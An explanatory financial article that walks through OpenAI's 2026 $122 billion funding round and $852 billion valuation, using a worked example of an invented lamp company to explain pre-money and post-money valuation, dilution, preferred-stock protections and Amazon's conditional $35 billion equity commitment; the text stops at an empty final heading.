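# OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, its $852 billion valuation and its plan to go public

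## OpenAI before the round, and how private funding works

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 31 March 2026 it closed a record private funding round, in which investors committed $122 billion at a price that valued the whole company at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Investors expected a stock market listing at a trillion dollars or more to follow. Four weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and new users. Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* relayed the story, along with the finance chief's worry about paying for future computing contracts. Shares in OpenAI's backers and suppliers fell, and *The AI bubble has a name*, a column in the London business paper City AM, equated the AI bubble with OpenAI. In October, Bloomberg's *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*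 reported that the listing had slipped to 2027. By the start of December OpenAI was struggling to fill a new round at $1.25 trillion, even though it had already cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026).

Nobody paid $852 billion for anything. To see where such a number comes from, it helps to start with a much smaller company.

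### How a private round sets a price

Larkspur, an invented firm that makes bicycle lamps, has two founders who each own half of its 8 million shares. They want $10 million for a factory, and they agree with an investor that the firm is worth $40 million just before the new investment. This is the pre-money valuation. It makes each existing share worth $5, so the investor's $10 million buys 2 million new shares. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment, here $50 million, so the investor owns 10/50 of the company, or 20%. Carta's guide for founders, *Private company valuations*, calls the two valuations "two sides of the same coin". Either one, together with the sum invested, determines the investor's share.

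Each founder used to hold 50% and now holds 40%. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), defines this as dilution, a fall in existing stockholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. Each founder's 4 million shares are still worth $20 million on paper, at $5 a share. Dilution loses the founders money only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth, but it reduces their share of the votes either way.

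Larkspur's $50 million valuation is based on only one investor's purchase of a fifth of the company. It applies the price that investor paid per share to the other 8 million shares, which nobody had sold.

The investor probably got a better kind of share, too. Holders of common stock typically vote for directors but are paid last, after lenders and holders of preferred stock, as the SEC explains. Suppose Larkspur's investor holds preferred stock with a right to either take its $10 million back first or convert into common stock. If a rival buys Larkspur for $12 million, the investor takes $10 million and the founders split $2 million, which is 25 cents a share. Above a sale price of $50 million, the investor does better by converting, and at $100 million it would get 20%, or $20 million. The $5 therefore bought a share plus some protection against a low sale price, and the headline valuation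 prices the founders' shares as if they had that protection as well. OpenAI's 2026 investors bought Series C preferred stock, which converts into common stock, so the same caution applies to the $852 billion valuation, though how much it matters depends on the protections in the contract.

Investors also don't have to pay all the money when they sign the deal. Larkspur's investor might pay $4 million at signing and $6 million once the factory opens. Each instalment is called a tranche. The full $10 million is committed capital, which is money an investor has agreed to provide, whether or not it has paid yet. Until the factory opens, Larkspur can spend only the first $4 million, and if the factory never opens, it may never receive the rest. An investor who is short of cash when a tranche is due can take out a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term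 funding.

OpenAI had already done a deal of this kind. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, committed up to $40 billion on 31 March 2025. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, the company paid $7.5 billion in April and another $22.5 billion on 26 December, while other investors put in $11 billion, for a total of $41 billion. Three-quarters of SoftBank's own money came almost nine months after the commitment, but all of it arrived, which is one reason to take such promises seriously.

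### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it set up a for-profit arm. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit's mission, according to Outlook Business. Large investors do not usually accept such caps. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

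OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the reorganized company. The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of other people. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held 26% of the new company at the time, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

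The Foundation's 26% stake would not normally give it control of OpenAI, but special voting rights let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. The board therefore answers to a charity, whether investors buy the stock privately or on an exchange. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contract that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

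Microsoft's stake is a real case of Larkspur's arithmetic. Microsoft (2025) put its holding at about $135 billion and 27%, and added that without OpenAI's recent funding rounds the figure would have been 32.5%. The gap is dilution. (Either stake, divided by its percentage, gives a value for the whole company of about $500 billion.)

Microsoft is also a supplier to OpenAI. In the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Contracts to buy computing capacity in future years are called compute commitments. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products, and the 2026 round revived that complaint on a larger scale. The October deal helped make such a round possible because, as Fortune (2025) reported, it lifted long-standing restrictions on OpenAI's ability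 to raise capital.

### The earlier prices

In early 2024 OpenAI employees sold some of their shares to private investors at a price that valued the company at about $80 billion. That October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, according to *IT'S OFFICIAL* (Mathews, 2024). SoftBank's March 2025 deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion post-money, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates*. SoftBank's $30 billion buys 10% at that valuation, which fits the roughly 11% stake it reported in December, since it had also bought shares the year before.

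By October 2025, OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion. That valuation came from a share sale on the secondary market, where investors trade existing private shares with one another and the company receives nothing. The early 2024 sale worked the same way, so both raised OpenAI's valuation without providing cash for computers.

Mathews calculated that the $157 billion price was 13 times the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025. At the time, Alphabet, Google's parent, traded at 5.3 times its projected revenue and the chipmaker Nvidia at roughly 16 times. OpenAI had projected $11.6 billion for 2025 but took in about $13 billion, so the buyers of October 2024 paid closer to 12 times 2025 revenue. The buyers of October 2025 paid about 38 times 2025 revenue. They were paying for growth in 2026 and beyond, but the higher multiple leaves much less room for a missed target.

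### What a stock market listing adds

A private round is an exempt offering, meaning the company sells shares without registering the sale with the SEC. The company largely chooses what information to disclose and to whom. It loses most of that choice in an initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public on a stock exchange.

A company going public has to file a registration document, Form S-1, with the SEC, but it may first submit a draft confidentially. Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process* explains that this draft must already be substantially complete and include a signed report from an independent auditor. While the review stays confidential, the company can delay or drop its plan without public scrutiny. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* requires the company to publish the document and its earlier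 drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which managers pitch the shares to investors. OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026).

After the listing the shares have a new price every trading day. Larkspur's $5 stands until the next deal, perhaps a year away, whatever happens to the market for lamps. Something similar happened in April 2026. In the week of the missed-target reports SoftBank's shares fell by nearly 12%, City AM noted, while OpenAI's own official valuation stayed at $852 billion, because it had no exchange price that could fall. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, has called an IPO a potential "trust-building moment", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported. (The $157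 billion in that headline is the $122 billion round in Singapore dollars, and has nothing to do with the 2024 valuation.)

### What OpenAI earned and spent in 2025

In June 2026, before any public S-1, the technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from audited OpenAI documents that the Financial Times had verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on leaked numbers until a listing produced the final versions. That is reasonable, but audited figures that two newsrooms have checked are far better evidence than most of what circulates about private companies.

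Revenue is what customers paid for the year's products and services. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

An annualised run rate takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a full year. OpenAI was bringing in about $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That gives a run rate of $24 billion, nearly double what the company took in that year. The run rate assumes that the best recent month will repeat, so for a growing company it is always higher than the past year's revenue. It can also change abruptly. In September 2026 OpenAI gave investors an annualised figure of $50 billion, which Landymore describes as nearly $20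 billion below what it had told them a month before.

The operating loss is the accounting loss from running the business, and it includes costs that use no cash, such as stock awards to staff. OpenAI's was $20.92 billion in 2025, on total costs of $34 billion. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, about $6 billion more than all revenue. Charges from Microsoft were $17.2 billion, roughly half of total costs. But revenue grew 3.5-fold while costs grew 2.7-fold, so OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.37 a year earlier.

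Cash burn is the amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received. People familiar with the accounts put it at closer to $8 billion for 2025, after excluding stock awards, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items. Cash burn determines how long OpenAI's money lasts. The operating loss better shows whether revenue from customers covers the cost of serving them and building the next model, because it includes staff and computing capacity that OpenAI pays for in shares or credits.

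The most quoted number from the leak, a net loss of $38.5 billion, is the least useful because it includes a charge of $41.55 billion, most of which came from the old corporate structure. Before the reorganisation, investors held rights that would convert into shares, and accounting rules required OpenAI to record those rights as a liability. As its valuation rose, so did the liability, and OpenAI recorded the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

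### Why it needed outside money

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had just over $50 billion of assets, almost half of it in cash. Fortune (2025) had reported in November that OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027, so revenue growth would at first increase the amount it burned. Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models, forecast that it would burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027.

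OpenAI had also announced compute commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years. The payments are not spread evenly, but they average $175 billion a year, more than 13 times its 2025 revenue. At that rate, the cash it held at the end of 2025 would have lasted less than two months. RTÉ reported a lower figure, a target of roughly $600 billion in compute spending up to 2030, which is still about 46 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

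OpenAI argues for spending ahead of its income because more computing capacity yields better models, which attract more users and paying businesses, whose money buys more capacity. It calls this cycle a flywheel. By OpenAI's count, the number of people using ChatGPT at least once a week grew from about 250 million in October 2024 to more than 900 million in March 2026, so there was demand. But OpenAI has to pay suppliers on the schedule in their contracts, and in 2025 revenue from customers covered less than 40% of its costs, so investors had to provide the rest.

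## How the $122 billion and the $852 billion add up

OpenAI gathered these promises in two steps, about a month apart, at the same share price. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion coming from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) also said the company expected more financial investors to join. They brought another $12 billion before OpenAI closed the round on 31 March.

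This produced three valuations. The pre-money figure is $730 billion. Adding the $110 billion that investors had committed by February gives $840 billion, and adding the final $122 billion instead gives $852 billion. The $12 billion difference is the late investors' money, and doesn't mean that anyone thought OpenAI had become more valuable during March.

Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026) gives a valuation of $730 billion in its February story and $852 billion in the March update above it. The whole difference is money that the investors had promised, though a reader could mistake it for a 17% gain in about a month. A fairer measure of how much existing shareholders gained is the rise from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion in February, which is 46% in four months.

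### The price of one share

OpenAI's two announcements don't give a price per share, but one can be worked out from Amazon's filings. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form listed companies use to report major deals to the SEC, describes a purchase of $15.0 billion of Series C preferred stock, due on 31 March, and a separate commitment to buy $35.0 billion more. The contract for the second purchase, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), lists 21,812,252 shares for the first purchase and 50,895,254 for the second. Amazon was to pay exactly $34,999,999,447.98 for the second.

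Dividing $15 billion by 21,812,252 shares gives about $687.69 a share. The exact figures for the second purchase give $687.6869 a share, so the two prices match.

The later investors seem to have paid the same price. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists $687.69 as the price of the round that closed on 31 March. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) also applies February's $730 billion pre-money valuation to all three of SoftBank's $10 billion instalments, the last due in October.

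With the price of one share, the valuations turn into share counts:

- $730 billion ÷ $687.6869 ≈ 1,061.5 million existing shares
- $122 billion ÷ $687.6869 ≈ 177.4 million new shares
- $852 billion ÷ $687.6869 ≈ 1,238.9 million shares in all

These counts are inferences from the price, but they can be checked against SoftBank's stake. SoftBank held roughly 11% of OpenAI in December 2025. If the existing shares fell from 100% of the company to 85.7%, that stake shrank to about 9.4%. SoftBank's new $30 billion buys another 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%, which is close to the approximately 13% that SoftBank Group expects to own.

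Forge Global also counts 177,406,218 new shares, within 100 of the result above. It labels them as outstanding, but they cannot all have been outstanding on the closing date, because Amazon had not yet bought 50.9 million of them. The same total share count seems to lie behind a higher valuation that circulated in June. According to oracore.dev's *OpenAI's private valuation hits $908.81B*, Forge was then quoting a price of $733.54 a share and an estimated valuation of $908.81 billion. Dividing the valuation by the price again gives 1,238.9 million shares. Forge may have done the same division, so this doesn't independently confirm the count. Vendors make such estimates by multiplying a recent price for some shares by the total number of shares.

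The implied total probably exceeds the number of shares that people hold, because the count behind a price in private deals commonly includes staff options and shares set aside for future awards. The OpenAI Foundation also has a warrant, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so investors cannot model the dilution, as Rolfes (2026) points out in *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analyst note for the data company PitchBook.

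OpenAI's October 2025 certificate of incorporation allows it to issue at most about 23.4 billion shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. If it had issued all of them and each were worth $687.69, OpenAI would be worth about $16 trillion.

Once investors have paid for all their shares, existing owners will hold a smaller part of a more valuable company. The Foundation, for example, held 26% in October. In February, OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion, which is roughly 21% of $852 billion and some $50 billion more on paper than in October.

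### Who committed the money

Three companies account for $110 billion of the $122 billion. The payment dates below come from Amazon's filing, SoftBank's notice and Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). The share counts and stakes are calculated from the share price of $687.69.

| Investor | Committed | Payment | New shares | Stake these shares buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March; $35 billion on conditions | 72.7 million | 5.9% |
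| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion around closing, then on 1 July and 1 October | 43.6 million | 3.5% |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion around closing, then on 1 July and 1 October | 43.6 million | 3.5% |
| Everyone else | about $12 billion | presumably at closing | 17.4 million | 1.4% |
| Total | $122 billion | | 177.4 million | 14.3% |

Amazon paid its first installment on time. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes the company's quarterly report, which records $15.0 billion invested in OpenAI's Series C between January and March.

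The headline $122 billion is committed capital, though, and on this schedule OpenAI could expect at most about $47 billion of it around the closing date. The $852 billion valuation includes the other $75 billion, which investors had yet to pay. At the same share price, counting only the shares investors had paid for gives a valuation of about $777 billion. If Nvidia and SoftBank pay in full but Amazon's conditional $35 billion never arrives, the valuation is $817 billion.

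The remaining $12 billion came from many investors. OpenAI says SoftBank co-led the round with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), D. E. Shaw Ventures, the Abu Dhabi technology investor MGX, the private equity firm TPG and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises. Other participants included BlackRock, Blackstone, Fidelity, Sequoia Capital, Temasek, Thrive Capital and the University of California's investment office. Microsoft also invested an undisclosed amount.

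The reported breakdown of this smaller sum falls about $2 billion short. Axios reports that individuals bought around $3 billion and institutions bought the remaining $7 billion, for a total of $10 billion, but the two announcements imply $12 billion. Perhaps some investors fell outside both categories, or one of the figures is imprecise. The gap doesn't affect the valuation.

Little of the money came from investors whose only interest was a good price. Amazon and Nvidia put up two-thirds of the round, and both sell computing to OpenAI. Amazon's cloud agreement with OpenAI carries the same date as its share purchase. SoftBank already owned a large stake, which it revalues every quarter, so a higher price for new shares also raises the profit it reports on its old ones. This doesn't make $687.69 the wrong price, but T. Rowe Price's willingness to pay it is better evidence of what the shares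 were worth than Amazon's, because T. Rowe Price has no chips or data centres to sell. The co-leads apart from SoftBank, together with all the other institutions, committed about $9 billion, or 7% of the round. Lead investors normally negotiate the price of a round, but the $730 billion valuation was public more than a month before OpenAI named the co-leads.

### Bank clients, ARK's funds and an unused credit line

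For the first time, OpenAI also raised money from individuals through banks, taking in more than $3 billion. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told Axios that the buyers were clients of three "very large banks". She presented the sale as part of OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, because it gives people access to the "economic upside" as well as to the technology. Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs* shows, however, that these buyers were wealthy.

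Everyone else got a much smaller opening through ARK Invest, the fund manager that Cathie Wood runs. ARK added OpenAI to three exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The three are ARK Innovation, ARK Blockchain & Fintech Innovation and ARK Next Generation Internet, according to Kawa's *OpenAI to be added to ARK's ETF lineup after completing funding round*. ARK put in about $240 million (Stocktwits, *Cathie Wood Makes $240M Bet In OpenAI's Mammoth Fundraise As IPO Looms*), and OpenAI made up 3.0% or 3.1% of each fund. An investor with $10,000 in ARK Innovation had about $310 in OpenAI. If OpenAI's price doubled and the fund's other holdings kept their value, the fund would gain about 3%.

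So the public's route into the round carried about 0.2% of the money. According to Emily Zheng, a PitchBook analyst quoted by Morningstar, banks and funds let OpenAI accept many investors without the paperwork of adding each one to its cap table, the register of who owns what. Demand for this kind of access can also drive a fund's price away from the value of its holdings. Kawa describes how the Fundrise Innovation Fund, which offers exposure to private companies, rose nearly 400% in four trading days and lost most of the gain in the next four. ARK's three funds hold too little OpenAI for that to happen to their prices.

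OpenAI also expanded a revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit, to about $4.7 billion. The lenders include JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and Rolfes names the last two as the banks leading OpenAI's listing. OpenAI had not borrowed any of the money when the round closed. The facility is debt, so it is not part of the $122 billion or the $852 billion. At 2025 rates of spending, it would cover less than two months of costs.

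### What Series C holders get

A certificate of designation sets out the rights of Series C stock. Amazon's contract refers to the certificate but does not include it, so the public record of those rights consists of a few clauses in Amazon's and SoftBank's documents, plus what data vendors report.

SoftBank Group states that its preferred shares in OpenAI convert automatically into common stock at an IPO or a related listing. Series C investors then own the same shares as the public and lose any extra claims they had. If Amazon buys its remaining shares after a listing, it will receive common stock at the same effective price.

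A second right protects investors if OpenAI later sells shares at a lower price. Each preferred share has a conversion price, which determines how many common shares it converts into. This presumably starts out equal to the purchase price, so that each preferred share converts into one common share. If OpenAI then sells new stock for less, the conversion price can fall, and each preferred share converts into more than one common share. Amazon's contract cites a section of the certificate on adjusting the conversion price. It also says that if any Series C shares get an adjustment for "dilutive issuances of equity", the shares Amazon has yet to buy get it too. That conditional wording leaves some doubt about whether, and how far, a low price alone triggers an adjustment.

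How much such a clause is worth depends on the formula. Suppose OpenAI raises $20 billion at $500 a share. Under a "full ratchet", the harshest common formula, the conversion price drops all the way to $500. The 177.4 million Series C shares would then convert into about 66.6 million additional shares, at the expense of every other owner. The more usual "weighted average" formula takes account of how small the cheap sale is beside the whole company:

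new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

Here A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually buys. With A at 1,238.9 million, B at 29.1 million and C at 40 million, the conversion price falls by less than 1%, to about $682, and Series C holders gain only about 1.5 million shares. The available documents do not show which formula OpenAI agreed to.

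The contract mentions a second class, Series C-NV. "NV" probably stands for "nonvoting", and such a class would suit an investor that wants the economic benefits without votes. Amazon already holds nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic, according to Calcbench. oracore.dev, citing Forge data, dates both classes to 31 March. The holders of the C-NV shares are not publicly known.

Amazon's and SoftBank's papers also don't give the liquidation preference, the amount that preferred holders may take first in a sale. Forge Global lists a Series C preference of 1.0 times the purchase price, ranking first in the order of payment. It is also "non-participating", which means that holders choose between taking their money back and converting, as Larkspur's investor did. These terms are ordinary and plausible, but a vendor's listing is weaker evidence than the certificate. It is unknown whether the holders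 have other protections, such as a guaranteed minimum return at an IPO or a veto over a listing at a low price.

Older classes of stock may have much less protection. Vested Finance's *OpenAI*, a page from a firm that markets indirect stakes in the company, lists issue prices of $306.86 for Series A and $47.14 for Series B, both dated to the October 2025 reorganisation. If every class has a claim to its own issue price, a Series C holder is entitled to more than twice as much per share as a Series A holder and nearly 15 times as much as a Series B holder.

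OpenAI's statement that all equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock" is only partly accurate. It is a fair contrast with the old capped returns, since everyone's shares now gain in proportion when the company does well. But the shares do not all carry the same control. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) records that the Foundation owns a separate Class N common stock. While it does, OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or to sell the company. If Forge's data are right, shareholders would also be treated differently in a sale at a low price.

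### When a post-money valuation runs too high

Unequal shares distort any post-money valuation, and Larkspur shows how large the error can be. Suppose a rival is equally likely to buy the company for $70 million or $6 million, and no other outcome is possible. At $70 million, the investor converts and gets 20%, or $14 million. At $6 million, it uses its right to be paid first and takes the whole amount. Its average payout is $10 million, the same as it paid, so the price was fair.

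The founders get $56 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one, or $28 million on average. Larkspur as a whole is therefore worth $38 million, and its post-money valuation of $50 million is 32% higher. The founders' shares are worth $3.50 each, not $5.

The same logic applies to real companies, which have many classes of stock and a wide range of possible outcomes. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, built a valuation model for venture-backed companies and applied it to 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the financial terms of the shares from legal filings and valued each class separately. The reported valuations had been calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest preferred stock. On average, the reported post-money valuations were 48% above the model's fair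 value, and for 14 companies they were more than 100% above it.

I don't think the evidence supports dividing OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 1.48 to correct for a 48% overstatement, which would give $576 billion.

The other shares would then have to be worth about $427 each, so 38% of the price of a Series C share would be payment for protection. That is a lot to pay for a simple right to get one's money back, especially one that lapses at an IPO.

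Suppose investors have paid for all their shares and a buyer offers $600 billion for OpenAI. On Forge's terms, Series C holders would take back their $122 billion, leaving about $450 for each of the other shares, compared with $484 per share in an equal split. If OpenAI instead listed on the stock exchange at $600 billion, Series C would convert, the preference would lapse, and every share would be worth $484. OpenAI is heading for a listing. Few companies could afford to buy it, and a sale would also need the Foundation's approval.

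A smaller correction is easier to defend. If Series C's protections account for 10% of its price, the other shares are worth 10% less than $687.69 and the company is worth $779 billion, so the $852 billion headline figure is 9% too high. A guaranteed return at the IPO, or a full ratchet that a low IPO price could trigger, would make the correction larger, because such terms pay out when the ordinary preference gives no protection. Gornall and Strebulaev could read the terms of the companies they studied in legal filings. For OpenAI, the decisive terms are still missing, so the 10% is only an illustration.

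Forge's June price of $733.54 suggests a small discount. Any buyers who paid that much for common stock without Series C's protections cannot have thought it was worth far less than $687.69. But trading in private shares is thin, and a price from a few sales is weak evidence of what more than a billion shares are worth.

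## Amazon's $50 billion and its conditions

Amazon's $50 billion was the largest investment in the round and the least certain. Amazon paid the first $15 billion by the end of March, but the other $35 billion, 29% of the $122 billion total, fell under a separate contract that it signed with OpenAI on 27 February 2026. Amazon said publicly that this money would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", though the contract allowed until the end of 2028.

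In such a contract, called an equity commitment letter, the investor promises to buy shares later at a price the two sides fix now. Amazon filed its letter with the SEC, with several passages blacked out. Amazon could come to buy the remaining shares in three ways.

| What happens | What Amazon buys | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon decides to buy | Any part of the shares, or all | The sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI |
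| OpenAI meets specified milestones | All remaining shares | Five business days after OpenAI notifies it |
| OpenAI prepares to go public in the United States | All remaining shares | The later of four weeks after OpenAI's notice and five business days after OpenAI publishes its S-1 |

Amazon's freedom to buy at any time amounts to a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price. If OpenAI's shares had risen to $1,000, Amazon could still have bought all 50.9 million at the round's price of $687.69 and made $15.9 billion on paper. If they had fallen to $400, it could have chosen not to buy. But under the other two rows of the table, Amazon had to buy at $687.69 a share once OpenAI met the milestones or started the listing process, even if the shares were worth $400.

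### The listing timetable

OpenAI had to give notice of a listing after confidentially filing its S-1 and at least six weeks before it expected the shares to trade. Amazon would then pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published the S-1, whichever was later. If OpenAI had planned to list on Friday 16 April 2027, for example, the notice would have been due by 5 March. If it had given notice that day and published its S-1 on 22 March, the two dates would have been 2 April and 29 March. Amazon would therefore have paid on 2 April, two weeks before the first trade. The S-1's publication would affect the payment date only if it came more than about three weeks after the notice.

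Under the dates in the letter, Amazon would normally have paid the $35 billion before the listing, and so before public investors had set a price. Amazon's own summary of the letter reads as if the payment would come afterwards, because it ties the obligation to OpenAI "consummating" a listing. OpenAI had to believe in good faith that the listing was likely before giving notice, but nothing in the visible text would have returned the money if OpenAI had then postponed.

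### What could have stopped the purchase

Even when a payment date arrived, Amazon had to pay only if OpenAI met a list of closing conditions, many of them standard. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief had to certify that the company's basic statements about itself were materially true and that it had kept its promises. Regulators had to have given the approvals the letter required, and no law or court order could forbid the purchase. OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy proceedings or have signed an agreement to sell itself.

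Amazon could waive any of these conditions, which made the one about a sale quite valuable to it. If a buyer had agreed to take over OpenAI at a high price, Amazon could have waived the condition and bought its OpenAI shares up to two business days before the takeover closed. If the price had been low, Amazon could have relied on the condition and kept its money.

The less ordinary conditions are redacted. One concerns a "Specified Event", whose definition is blacked out, and two more, under the heading "Commercial Agreements", have no readable text. So outsiders could not have worked out in March how likely Amazon was to pay.

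Amazon could almost certainly pay. The formal buyer was a Nevada subsidiary that might have held no money, but Amazon.com, Inc. guaranteed its obligations "irrevocably and unconditionally". This was a guarantee of payment, so OpenAI could demand the money from the parent without first pursuing the subsidiary. Either side could also ask a Delaware court to order the other to complete the purchase. Damages could not exceed the unpaid part of the $35 billion, except for intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for January to March, shows $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, about four times what it still owed.

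Four things would end the commitment:

- Amazon had paid in full.
- The two companies' joint collaboration agreement, a commercial contract signed the same day, had validly ended.
- A Specified Event had begun before a listing and was still unresolved 12 months after it.
- The date had reached 31 December 2028.

The collaboration agreement covers the sale and use of OpenAI's models, but it is also one of the conditions on Amazon's investment. If it had collapsed in May, OpenAI would have lost its claim to $35 billion of equity as well as a sales channel. The listed conditions do not include the separate contract under which OpenAI buys cloud computing, though the undisclosed commercial conditions may well cover it.

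### The blacked-out milestones

The trigger for the second row of the table is a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon redacted the definition from the letter, leaving three asterisks in brackets. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, listed the definition among the key terms missing from the filing, along with the meaning of a material breach. Amazon says it left such passages out because the information "is not material" and is of a kind it treats as private. That may be defensible for Amazon's shareholders, given the company's size, but the definition was about the most material fact in the document for anyone trying to judge whether OpenAI had really raised $122 billion.

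The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in February that the money depended on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that performs at a human level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) repeated this and judged a listing more likely. Tom's Hardware also repeated it, and both outlets credited The Information, so the claim rests on one report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) referred more cautiously to a "technological milestone".

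The wording of the condition changed in summaries of the Financial Times's end-of-July story about the investment. A Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股*, described it as a breakthrough in AI technology, while a Greek one, LiFO's *Amazon*, described it as the presentation of an innovative product.

The AGI report may be right, but Amazon has confirmed only that there were "specified milestones". The notice rules are a small clue to their form. OpenAI had two business days after the event to tell Amazon, and Amazon then had five to provide up to $35 billion, so the undisclosed definition presumably sets a test that OpenAI can pass on a particular day. That test could be a revenue figure. It could be AGI only if the contract also said how to recognise it or who decides.

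### What the two companies agreed to sell each other

Amazon and OpenAI also signed two commercial agreements on the day they signed the letter. The larger by value was for cloud computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and it added $100 billion over eight years to OpenAI's existing seven-year, $38 billion AWS contract. RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* described that earlier contract as OpenAI's first big push after the October 2025 restructuring.

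Spread evenly, the extra $100 billion comes to $12.5 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The older contract adds about $5.4 billion a year. At that combined rate, Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover less than three years of OpenAI's bills from Amazon. The actual bills will probably vary from year to year because part of the capacity is not yet available to OpenAI.

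That part is two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Trainium is the AI chip Amazon designs as an alternative to Nvidia's. The industry measures data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. Two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's use of this capacity begins to ramp up only in 2027, according to Amazon's first-quarter results, and Tom's Hardware describes the capacity as split between the third and fourth generations of the chip.

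Amazon disclosed in its quarterly report that the $100 billion expansion "includes contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", which the announcement did not mention. Amazon does not explain these obligations, but they probably require Trainium chips to meet some standard, and OpenAI's spending commitment may be relaxed if the chips fall short. If so, the $100 billion commitment is also conditional, in a way that protects OpenAI.

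Under the joint collaboration agreement, AWS became the only outside cloud provider through which businesses can get OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Amazon and OpenAI also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products and to build a "stateful runtime environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. This environment would let an agent keep its memory and context from one step of a job to the next.

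This gave OpenAI access to the many businesses that already buy from AWS, and let Amazon offer OpenAI's models alongside those of Anthropic, in which it had also invested. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said at the time that he expected OpenAI to be one of the "very big winners" in the long term. He also told CNBC, according to GeekWire, that the partnership was already in Amazon's projections when it announced about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Amazon was therefore already planning to build data centres with OpenAI in mind as a customer.

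Amazon tied investment to computing more tightly in a deal with Anthropic. After March, it agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic, with the amount starting at zero and rising as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic can draw on the money in exchange for convertible notes or, after a listing, common stock. The visible text of OpenAI's letter doesn't link funding to delivered capacity in this way, and Amazon could pay OpenAI without waiting for a data centre to open.

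### Amazon pays without a listing

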